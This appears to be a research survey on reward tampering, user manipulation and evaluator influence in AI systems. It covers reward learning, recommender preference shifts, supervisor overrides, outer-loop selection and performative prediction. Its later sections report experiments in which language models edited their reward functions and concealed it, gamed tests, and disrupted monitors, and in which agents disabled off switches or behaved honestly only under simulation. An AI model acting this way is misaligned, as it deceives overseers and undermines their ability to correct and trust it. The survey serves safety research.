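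The stronger condition rules out the chess program as described, but it protects less than it seems to. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The chess program therefore has such a counterpart, which also swaps. These counterparts can have odd reward functions. In the careers example, if both parents would say "banker", the counterpart's reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The condition requires some fact about the world to fix the reward, but designers still have to make sure it is the right fact.

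### Inferring the reward, or predicting what it would have been

Everitt and colleagues describe two designs with such a target. In *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that its user wants long answers. It expects a thumbs-up for a long answer 80% of the time if the user wants them and 40% of the time otherwise. A thumbs-up then raises its estimate to $0.8/(0.8+0.4)$, or about 67%. If the assistant begs for the thumbs-up and knows that begging works on every user, the thumbs-up is not evidence and the estimate stays at 50%.

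This protection depends on the *likelihood*, the agent's model of how feedback arises from what the user wants. If the designers left begging out of the model, the assistant would wrongly move to 67%. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn the likelihood from its own data, and the designers have to supply it along with the starting probabilities. Designers often assume that people pick better options more often than worse ones, which doesn't describe a user whom the agent has deceived. An agent with a bad likelihood may also dismiss a correction it should have followed.

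The other design uses a *counterfactual reward function*. The designers choose a safe policy that has little influence on the user. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have given it under that policy, and pursues that one. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward described in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the description itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward the envelope would have described had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

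This design doesn't need a likelihood, but it needs a safe policy and good predictions of what would have happened under that policy. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent can learn to make these predictions if the user's feedback arises in the same way in the actual and hypothetical cases. Even then, the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose the safe policy is to stay silent, and a user realises only after a misleading answer that they want sources for every claim. The agent has no reason to honour that request, because the user would not have made it if the agent had stayed silent.

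Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual design on a small grid with Q-learning agents. The grid has money for the banker one step north of the start and a stethoscope for the doctor one step south. The father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent gives both careers equal weight until it hears a parent's answer, then adopts the first one it hears. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to walk to the mother, so it pursues whichever career she would name. The researchers treated her answer as correct and averaged the results over 1,000 training runs.

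| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother first, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent knows that either parent would say "doctor". It avoids asking them because the money still counts for half its value while the agent is undecided. If the agents know that the parents agree but don't know which career they would name, and each career is equally likely, both agents ask the father and earn 5.2 on average.

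Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions much like those for the ignoring agent, each design gives the agent only one reason to influence the feedback: to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, since the agent then tries to learn what people want, but it could also go badly wrong, as in their example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Unlike the ignoring agent, these agents can plan for several possible future rewards, which may make them more careful about side effects.

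A more practical difficulty is that developers like to change their methods as they go. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers have to get a great deal right in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining an uninfluenceable process with the approach of ignoring influence. The agent follows the uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will ever replace it, so it has no reason to resist if someone does.

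Neither condition covers everything people usually mean by manipulation. A fixed reward for high user ratings is trivially uninfluenceable, but a system pursuing it can still gain by influencing the users, as the ignoring agent can.

### Penalising shifts in what users want

Recommender systems pose this problem because they get clicks from people whose tastes they help form. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before anyone deploys it. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences and uses them to predict that user's next choice. The designers can then simulate the same users with the new recommender, one choice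 at a time.

The method doesn't require a theory of how preferences change, but it assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. It represents an item and a user's preferences as vectors, $x$ and $u$, and models the user's engagement with the item as $x\cdot u$.

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They choose some shifts that they consider fairly safe and flag large departures from them. One safe option is no change from the initial preferences, $u_0$. Another is whatever change would occur if the recommender picked content at random, which gives preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ at time $t$. They then train the recommender to maximise the sum over time of

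$$x_t\cdot u_t\;+\;\nu_1\,x_t\cdot u_0\;+\;\nu_2\,x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}},$$

where the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the two comparisons count. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight. A recommender does well on this sum if people like its choices now and would also have liked them with the preferences they started with, or with those they would have developed under random content.

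The tests used simulated users whose true preferences the researchers could observe directly. Some recommenders planned only one step ahead, while others planned over a long horizon.

| Recommender | Engagement, current preferences | Engagement, initial preferences | Engagement, random-content preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
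| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender shifted its users' tastes away from where they began and toward one narrow range. By the end, users were happily clicking on things they would not have cared for at the start. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far. It could not plan to benefit from a later change in their tastes, so this is another case of influence without an incentive to influence.

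Carroll and colleagues designed the environment to give a long-horizon system an incentive to shift users' tastes, by making users with certain tastes more predictable and therefore more profitable. The results show what can happen, but not how often it does. The penalty also reduced engagement more than the paper's description of a slight loss suggests, since the long-horizon recommender's engagement fell by about 30%. The penalised recommenders did well on measures they had been trained to maximise, which doesn't establish that users were better off.

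Real designers can't observe users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders with their learned model of users, the penalised system still scored higher, but the model understated the problem. In this test, the method was least accurate for the system it was supposed to catch, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, which scored 7.17 in total by the model's estimate but only 3.36 by the users' true preferences. The estimate for the penalised system was close.

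### When the standard of judgement changes too

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines what a system should maximise if its actions change what people want. Its formal model is a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, there are states $s$ and actions $a$. The person also has a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgement. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's action can affect both kinds of state:

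$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim \mathcal T(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob in his natural state gives being shown them a score of −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives further exposure a score of +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he had become a conspiracy theorist, while conspiracy-theorist Bob would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the designers have to decide which set to use.

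The most familiar answer is to score each moment by what Bob wants at that moment. If doing nothing earns 0, showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps earns $-100+100(H-1)$, which is positive once $H$ exceeds 2. An AI that interacts with Bob for three steps or more will therefore convert him. The paper compares this answer with seven others:

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
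|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if there is time for it to pay off |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Rules out improving on that course, and can still cause harmful change |
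| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter the natural course of their preferences | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and still rewards some influence |
| Privileged reward | A reward function that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can change the person |
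| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person | Often allows only inaction |

Initial reward is close to holding the evaluator fixed, as the case for ignoring recommends. Besides locking Bob in, it can change people's tastes by accident. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him until he succeeds. But being a poet makes him dislike the life, with a reward of −10 per step, and the assistant keeps him at it because his original self would have approved.

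Myopic reward fails on clickbait, which gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next step always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can account for the lost trust. But a longer horizon also gives the system time to influence people in more elaborate ways, and more time to gain reward from doing so. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

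ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for all }\theta.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The rule permits influence when all versions would welcome it. In Bob's case the versions disagree, so the AI does nothing. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, a drawback the original paper also acknowledges. If one possible version of a patient would rather stay ill, ParetoUD could forbid a therapy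 chatbot from helping.

### Choosing a baseline, and the influence people want

The limit on influence can be zero for a reward function stored on a server, since nobody wants the policy to rewrite it. People change all the time, so a limit on influencing them needs a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues' envelope requires a safe policy as its baseline, and ParetoUD requires a notion of doing nothing, but neither is neutral. Carroll and colleagues trusted random content to stand in for having no recommender, but it also influenced their simulated users, pushing them in the opposite direction from the trained systems.

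Experimenters have to make the same kind of choice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often people change their beliefs after talking to a model, compared with people who use static flip cards. This comparison is sensible because it excludes changes the cards would have caused anyway. The same model might appear much less influential if the baseline were, for example, a conversation with a well-informed friend.

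Even a good baseline shows only how large a change is, not whether it is desirable. Suppose Bob is a pupil who hates reading, and the AI's action is to teach him. He scores the first lesson at −100 and later ones at +100. The mathematics is the same as before, but most people would want the AI to go ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that retelling the story in its own example can likewise make the influence seem desirable without changing the formal structure. A limit on the amount of influence would treat the teaching case and the conspiracy theorist case alike.

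Too strict a limit also does harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that anchoring people to their present values may keep them from experiences that often change values. It cites Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves together, so that no one self has complete authority. But an AI that helps shape the future self also shapes part of the weighted average, so the weights would have to account for how each self came about.

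Several recent papers therefore look at the kind of influence instead of the amount. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a rubric for judging whether a chatbot has distorted a user's values. Helping people articulate values they already held doesn't count as distortion, nor does correcting a factual mistake on which a moral view rested. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants respect unusual values. For example, a simulated user might care more about palindromes than money, and the benchmark checks whether the assistant accepts this or steers the user towards the money.

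*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. This definition separates a teacher from a con artist without needing a baseline. But it doesn't cover the short-horizon recommender, which changed people's tastes with no hidden plan to do so. That kind of drift is the main reason to limit influence in addition to removing incentives.

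Sorting good changes from bad ones also requires knowing what caused them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral choices shift over time. An AI should probably follow the later decision if someone decides differently after thinking harder, but it may be better to wait if their view is still forming. The choices alone may look the same in both cases.

Users can also limit some of the influence themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who react to a recommender's effect on their opinions. Under some conditions, such a user prefers an adaptive policy to a fixed one, even though adapting means consuming less content. This lets the person affected choose the baseline, but it works only if they notice that their opinions are drifting and mind it.

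Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being within several constraints, including limits on how far it may shift the person's preferences and beliefs. Other constraints cap the conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values, and how much the person would regret the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they end up with. On its own, the regret constraint has the same flaw as final reward, because Bob would regret nothing once converted. The other constraints would have to prevent his conversion, and someone must set a tolerance for each. Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and have not tested it.

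## Does an incentive left out of the objective stay out of the trained system?

A diagram can show that a policy gains nothing, under its training objective, by changing its evaluator. Concluding that the trained system won't try to change it takes four premises:

1. The training objective gives the policy no credit for changing its evaluator.
2. The learning algorithm moves the policy towards what that objective favours.
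3. Nothing else in development selects policies by a measure that does give such credit.
4. The policy goes on behaving this way in use, even when it meets chances to tamper that training never offered.

Diagrams support only the first premise. The others depend on the algorithm's details, how developers choose among models, and how trained networks generalise.

### When a supervisor overrides the agent

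Everitt and colleagues cited analyses suggesting that Q-learning naturally ignores later changes to its reward function, while some variants of SARSA do not. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studied a closely related case, in which something replaces the action the policy chose, as when a safety driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car. An algorithm ignores such overrides if it learns the policy that would be best without them.

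Q-learning and SARSA both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state. The algorithms differ in their choice of $a'$. Q-learning uses whichever action has the highest estimate in $s'$. "Empirical" SARSA uses the action that actually happens next, overrides included. "Virtual" SARSA draws an action from the policy, even if the supervisor then replaces it. Evolution strategies, a fourth method, skip these estimates. They try many variants of the policy and favour those with the highest total reward.

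All four methods aim at the same optimal policy in an ordinary environment, but not when the agent's actions can be overridden. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge to the values of the environment without overrides if every action keeps occurring in every state. Empirical SARSA accounts for future overrides but not for a possible override of its present action, while evolution strategies account for both.

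One of their tests involves a supervisor who relies on simulation. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and the reward function has a flaw that it can exploit in either. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result:

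| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Resulting reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual SARSA | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Q-learning values the real task at 3 because it assumes that the best action will follow, although the supervisor stops that action every time. Empirical SARSA learns that the real task usually leads to −3, so it retreats to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies find a policy that is honest only in the supervisor's simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents may be the best to have, since the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward function is flawed.

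But an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's interruptions will also ignore damage to itself, unless its designers treat the two differently. In one small grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA mostly left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two methods disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Designers can separate damage from interruptions by recording the move that a drunk agent intended instead of the one it made. Q-learning then treats the random moves as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

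So an instruction to "maximise reward" doesn't determine whether a system will work around its supervisor. The proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action, not neural networks, and the four methods don't include the policy-gradient algorithms standard for language models. These results therefore don't show that a language model will ignore its overseers.

### How an average can reward tampering

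Even a method designed to remove the incentive to tamper can fail because of a small omission. In decoupled approval, the supervisor judges an action that the policy sampled independently of the one it took. Uesato and colleagues found that a Q-learning version can still learn to tamper if its designers leave out one correction to the step sizes.

Take the earlier example of an honest action that deserves a score of 1 and a tampering action that deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives. At any moment, the supervisor's scores favour honesty by 1 on average, since the bonus doesn't depend on which action the supervisor judges. But a Q-learning agent changes its mind during training. Suppose that it spends half its time in an honest phase, when it takes the honest action 90% of the time, and half in a tampering phase, when it tampers 90% of the time. The judged action follows the same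 probabilities. The average bonus is then 1 in the honest phase and 9 in the tampering phase:

| Phase | Average score when honesty is judged | Average score when tampering is judged |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Tampering | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

Honesty scores higher than tampering in both rows. But the agent keeps one running average per action, and 90% of the judgements of honesty come from the honest phase, when bonuses are rare. Its average for honesty is therefore $0.9\times2+0.1\times10=2.8$. For tampering, 90% of the judgements come from the tampering phase, so the average is $0.1\times1+0.9\times9=8.2$, and the agent rates tampering much higher than honesty.

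Statisticians call this confounding. The judged action has no effect on the bonus, but both depend on which action the policy currently favours. The correction weights each judgement in inverse proportion to the probability that the policy would choose that action. Both phases then count equally, and the averages become 6 for honesty and 5 for tampering. The policy-gradient version needs no separate correction, because its update already divides by this probability.

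Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. The agent preferred honesty on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs with the correction, but in only 15 runs without it. In the uncorrected version, the agent's estimate of the value of honesty rose gradually until it exceeded the estimate for tampering. The agent then switched to honesty, the bonuses stopped, and the estimate for honesty fell sharply. Agents that started with a low estimate for tampering often stayed honest even without the correction. In the *REALab* apple task, omitting the correction raised tampering only from 12% to 19% of episodes.

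The causal diagram and the supervisor's feedback are the same with and without the correction. Anyone who checked only whether the judged action could affect its own score would have approved both versions.

### Outer loops that count what training ignores

Developers usually run several training processes, compare the results and keep the best. This selection is an *outer loop* around training, and it may reward influence on the evaluator that training ignores.

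Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2020. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training. To find out which algorithms reveal incentives, they built two tests so simple that any learner could act on the incentive if training rewarded doing so.

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0. The best predictions are 0 and 0. But if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25, but removes all the error on the first number one step later. A learner that minimizes only its present error should never do this.

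The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

By defecting, the agent always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next step. It trains only on its present reward ($\gamma=0$), so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice an agent makes to change its future circumstances.

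Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Then Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% of the learners with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The measure of performance stayed the same, and each learner still trained only on its current error or reward. But large populations often failed the tests, especially when copying was frequent.

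The outer loop's longer timescale is part of the explanation. A learner that invested early in an interval has an easier problem at the end, when the outer loop compares scores. But the agents cooperated even when the outer loop acted after every step, probably because an agent's current and previous actions are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it earns 0, while an established defector earns −½. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, although either agent would earn more at that moment by defecting.

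To separate these explanations, the researchers tried algorithms with only one of the two features. An outer loop that used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the summed reward over each interval produced cooperation only when intervals were longer than one step. Q-learning with no outer loop also failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. In the runs that the paper plots, its agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The cause is the same kind of confounding as in the tampering example, since most of the agent's experience of cooperating came right after it had cooperated. This failure required a special starting point, and without it Q-learning always learned to defect.

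Their remedy, *context swapping*, runs many copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates now improves the next reward of whichever learner arrives after it, so cooperating doesn't raise its own score. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop acts. Swapping brought the results of both tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training and eliminated all the Q-learning failures. The worst remaining case was a population of ten with one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

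Swapping did not reduce the drift in users' interests in the simulated recommender, and Farquhar and colleagues' experiment showed the same. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit that environment, because the groups of users become more different and the best recommendations for one group are no longer the best for another. The outer loop, population-based training, increased the drift only once accuracy passed about 60%. At low accuracy, recommenders trained with it changed their users less than ordinary ones did. A weak system may therefore pass a test that a stronger one trained in the same way would fail.

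Ordinary development contains milder outer loops. Krueger and colleagues count automatic methods for choosing among models and for setting hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, as the same kind of learning. Choosing which model to release can have the same effect. Suppose a company trains five versions of an assistant against a frozen reward model, gives each to a different group of users for a month, and releases the one with the highest ratings in the final week. A version that happens to make its users easier to please is more likely to be released, even though no training step rewarded it for doing so.

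Selection of this kind is probably much weaker than population-based training, which copies the parameters themselves many times in one run. A hyperparameter search affects behaviour only indirectly, and a release decision may involve only a handful of candidates. But the effects could accumulate if the company starts each new round of training from the last winner. The company could apply the idea behind swapping by collecting the final ratings from people who had never used that version. Those ratings would also miss some legitimate benefits, such as what a pupil learns from a tutor over a month.

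### From gaming a test to interfering with it

The fourth premise is about generalisation. A policy that never gained anything by changing its evaluator during training may still change it later, because training taught it something broader, such as getting a high score by any available means. This is most worrying when training has rewarded *gaming*, which means exploiting a flawed evaluator without necessarily changing it.

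In 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Carson Denison trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, beginning with flattery. Some of the models then edited their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do, and hid what they had done. In one example, a model changed its reward so that it always received a perfect 100 and didn't tell the user. The models edited their reward in less than 1% of attempts, but later training against gaming did not eliminate the behavior. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, points out that the artificial sequence of tasks may not resemble anything that arises naturally. *Honesty to Subterfuge* did not use such a sequence. It let GPT-4o-mini reflect on its earlier attempts at a task and trained it on the successful ones, and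 the model still sometimes edited its reward function.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) shows more clearly that gaming itself spreads to other tasks. It compares four pairs of openly available models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The models were tested in eight situations where they could score well by doing something their developers didn't want, such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota. The training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding situations but only 43% in the others. Much of the training consisted of mathematics and coding problems, so gaming seems to spread most readily to tasks like those in training. Some of the increase may also reflect greater skill, because the earlier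 models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it.

In other experiments, researchers deliberately reward gaming in one setting and then look for it in others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to game a toy number puzzle also gamed standard programming problems, though less often when the problems were harder. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned to exploit tests in some ways and then given tests with different weaknesses. GPT-OSS models exploited the new weaknesses more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

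Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether prior training in good conduct would keep a model from learning to game evaluations. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, which included a rule never to game an evaluation, and then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded gaming. They measured gaming on new programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution can't pass. Without the constitution, the rate of gaming on one set of these problems rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to game, even when about a quarter of the later training still rewarded following it. On one set of problems, automated monitors also caught a smaller share of their gaming.

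The constitution still had some effect further from the training tasks. On short written exercises, the models trained on it gamed about half as often as the others. Rewarded gaming did not lead to flagrantly malicious behaviour, which stayed near zero in every model. The study used one fairly small model, and every coding environment in training could be gamed, which is worse than a developer would normally allow.

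Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the experiments that come closest to interference with an evaluator, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to game coding tests went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. They trained four open models on coding problems with deliberate weaknesses, then tested the models' behaviour in several ways, including whether a model disrupts the system that monitors it.

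In one version, the instructions described the weaknesses and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them anyway. In the runs with the most misbehaviour overall, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model disrupted its monitor in 1% to 2% of attempts, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo in 7%, and GPT-OSS-20B in 18%. In another version, the models learned about the weaknesses from invented documents before the coding training. Only the Olmo models then learned to exploit them, and they disrupted monitoring in 4% to 15% of attempts. Golechha and colleagues compared the models with controls that had the same coding training but no weaknesses to exploit. In the version with instructions, most models disrupted monitoring more often than their controls, but GPT-OSS-120B hardly differed from its control.

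Gaming thus spreads reliably to similar tests, while some models interfere with a monitor and others hardly do so at all. Low rates of interference are not very reassuring in a system that millions of people use, but they don't suggest that a model which games its tests will generally act against its evaluators. All of these experiments rewarded gaming, and none compared a policy whose objective ignored its influence on the evaluator with one whose objective counted it. They show that training with a flawed evaluator can produce habits that the objective's diagram doesn't predict, but it remains unknown how much those habits would weaken if designers removed the incentive to tamper.

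### Checking the objective against the algorithm

The diagrams are still useful. Uesato and colleagues argue that the two kinds of analysis complement each other. Reasoning about objectives leaves out detail and so suggests designs worth trying, such as decoupling. Studying the algorithm step by step then tests whether the assumptions hold. They developed their own method this way, starting with the idea of independent judgement and then analysing the updates, which showed that Q-learning needed the correction.

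Langlois and Everitt draw diagrams of what each algorithm effectively optimises, which may differ from the environment it trains in. The diagram for Q-learning leaves out the overrides and correctly predicts that the agent will not resist them. But empirical SARSA has no single-decision diagram of this kind, because its update rule doesn't correspond to a well-defined optimisation problem. Tests like those of Krueger and colleagues can help there, since they need only the code and can include the outer loop.

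Generalisation is harder to check in advance. Uesato and colleagues ask whether an agent could still develop a tendency to tamper even if safeguards prevented all tampering during training. They leave the question open and suggest starting with simple linear models. They would also like to examine trained networks directly, which they consider a major unsolved problem.

Developers can test a finished model for tampering and refuse to release it if they find any. This works only if the test can still detect it. Uesato and colleagues, whose own agent learned to evade its detector, warn that the problem may otherwise seem to have gone away. If developers keep retraining and retesting until a model passes, the release test becomes an outer loop too, and may select for tampering it can't detect, even if the detector never contributes to a training score.

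## Does retraining on the system's own outputs correct errors or compound them?

When developers retrain an evaluator or a policy on the policy's own outputs, each round may correct the last round's errors or compound them. The clearest theory of when each happens comes from a simpler loop, in which a model's predictions change the data it learns from next.

### When a model changes its own data

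A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions *performative* and work out when a developer can ignore this effect and keep retraining.

Let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a data point $z$. Repeated retraining follows the rule

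$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

This rule is myopic, because each new model fits only the data that its predecessor produced. A *stable point* $\theta_S$ is a model that retraining leaves as it is, because no other model has a lower loss on the data that $\theta_S$ produces. An *optimal point* $\theta_O$ minimises the *performative risk*, which counts the model's effect on the data:

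$$\theta_O=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining can at best find a stable point. A foresighted method aims for an optimal one.

The *sensitivity* of the data to the model is the smallest number $\varepsilon$ for which

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of models. $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Two properties of the loss matter as well. Its *strong convexity* $m$ is a lower limit on how sharply it curves upwards in every direction. Its *smoothness* $M$ is an upper limit on how fast its gradient changes as the parameters or the data change.

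Perdomo and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon<m/M$, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any start:

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_S\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon M}{m}\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta_S\rVert.$$

Moving the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the gradient by at most $\varepsilon M$. The loss has curvature of at least $m$, so the new minimum is at most $\varepsilon M/m$ away from the old one. If that ratio is below 1, each round changes the model less than the round before.

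*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Squared error has $m=M$, so the threshold is $\varepsilon=1$. Suppose the true watch time is 2 minutes plus half the prediction. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives predictions of 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, approaching 4. If the watch time is instead 2 minutes plus one and a half times the prediction, retraining gives 2, 5, 9.5, 16.25 and keeps growing.

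Weak influence also limits what the developer loses by ignoring it. If the loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of change in the data, then

$$\lVert\theta_O-\theta_S\rVert\le\frac{2G\varepsilon}{m}.$$

Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples showing that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the convergence theorem's conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however small $\varepsilon$ is. For example, suppose the loss is $\theta z$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and the data at $z=\varepsilon\theta$. When the model is at 1, the data are slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at −1 and retraining moves the model there. The data then become slightly negative, retraining moves the model back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

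Retraining can settle even when the theoretical conditions for it aren't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained on 18,357 credit records while borrowers adjusted three of their ten features to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. A version that took one gradient step per round also settled when borrowers reacted weakly, although even the weakest reaction tested exceeded the limit in the corresponding theorem.

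### A stable point can still be a bad one

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that retraining can converge reliably to the worst model available. In a simple version of their example, the loss is $-\theta z+\tfrac12\theta^2$, with $\theta$ again between −1 and 1, and the data sit at $z=0.75\,\theta$. Here $m=M=1$, so a sensitivity of 0.75 is below the threshold. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so the model shrinks towards 0. But the performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. The bound on the distance between the stable and optimal points is 1.5, which rules out no allowed model because they all lie within 1 of the stable point.

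This can happen when $\varepsilon$ lies between half the threshold and the threshold. Miller and colleagues prove that below half the threshold, and under an extra condition on how the data respond, the performative risk is convex. A method that accounts for the model's influence can then find the optimum efficiently.

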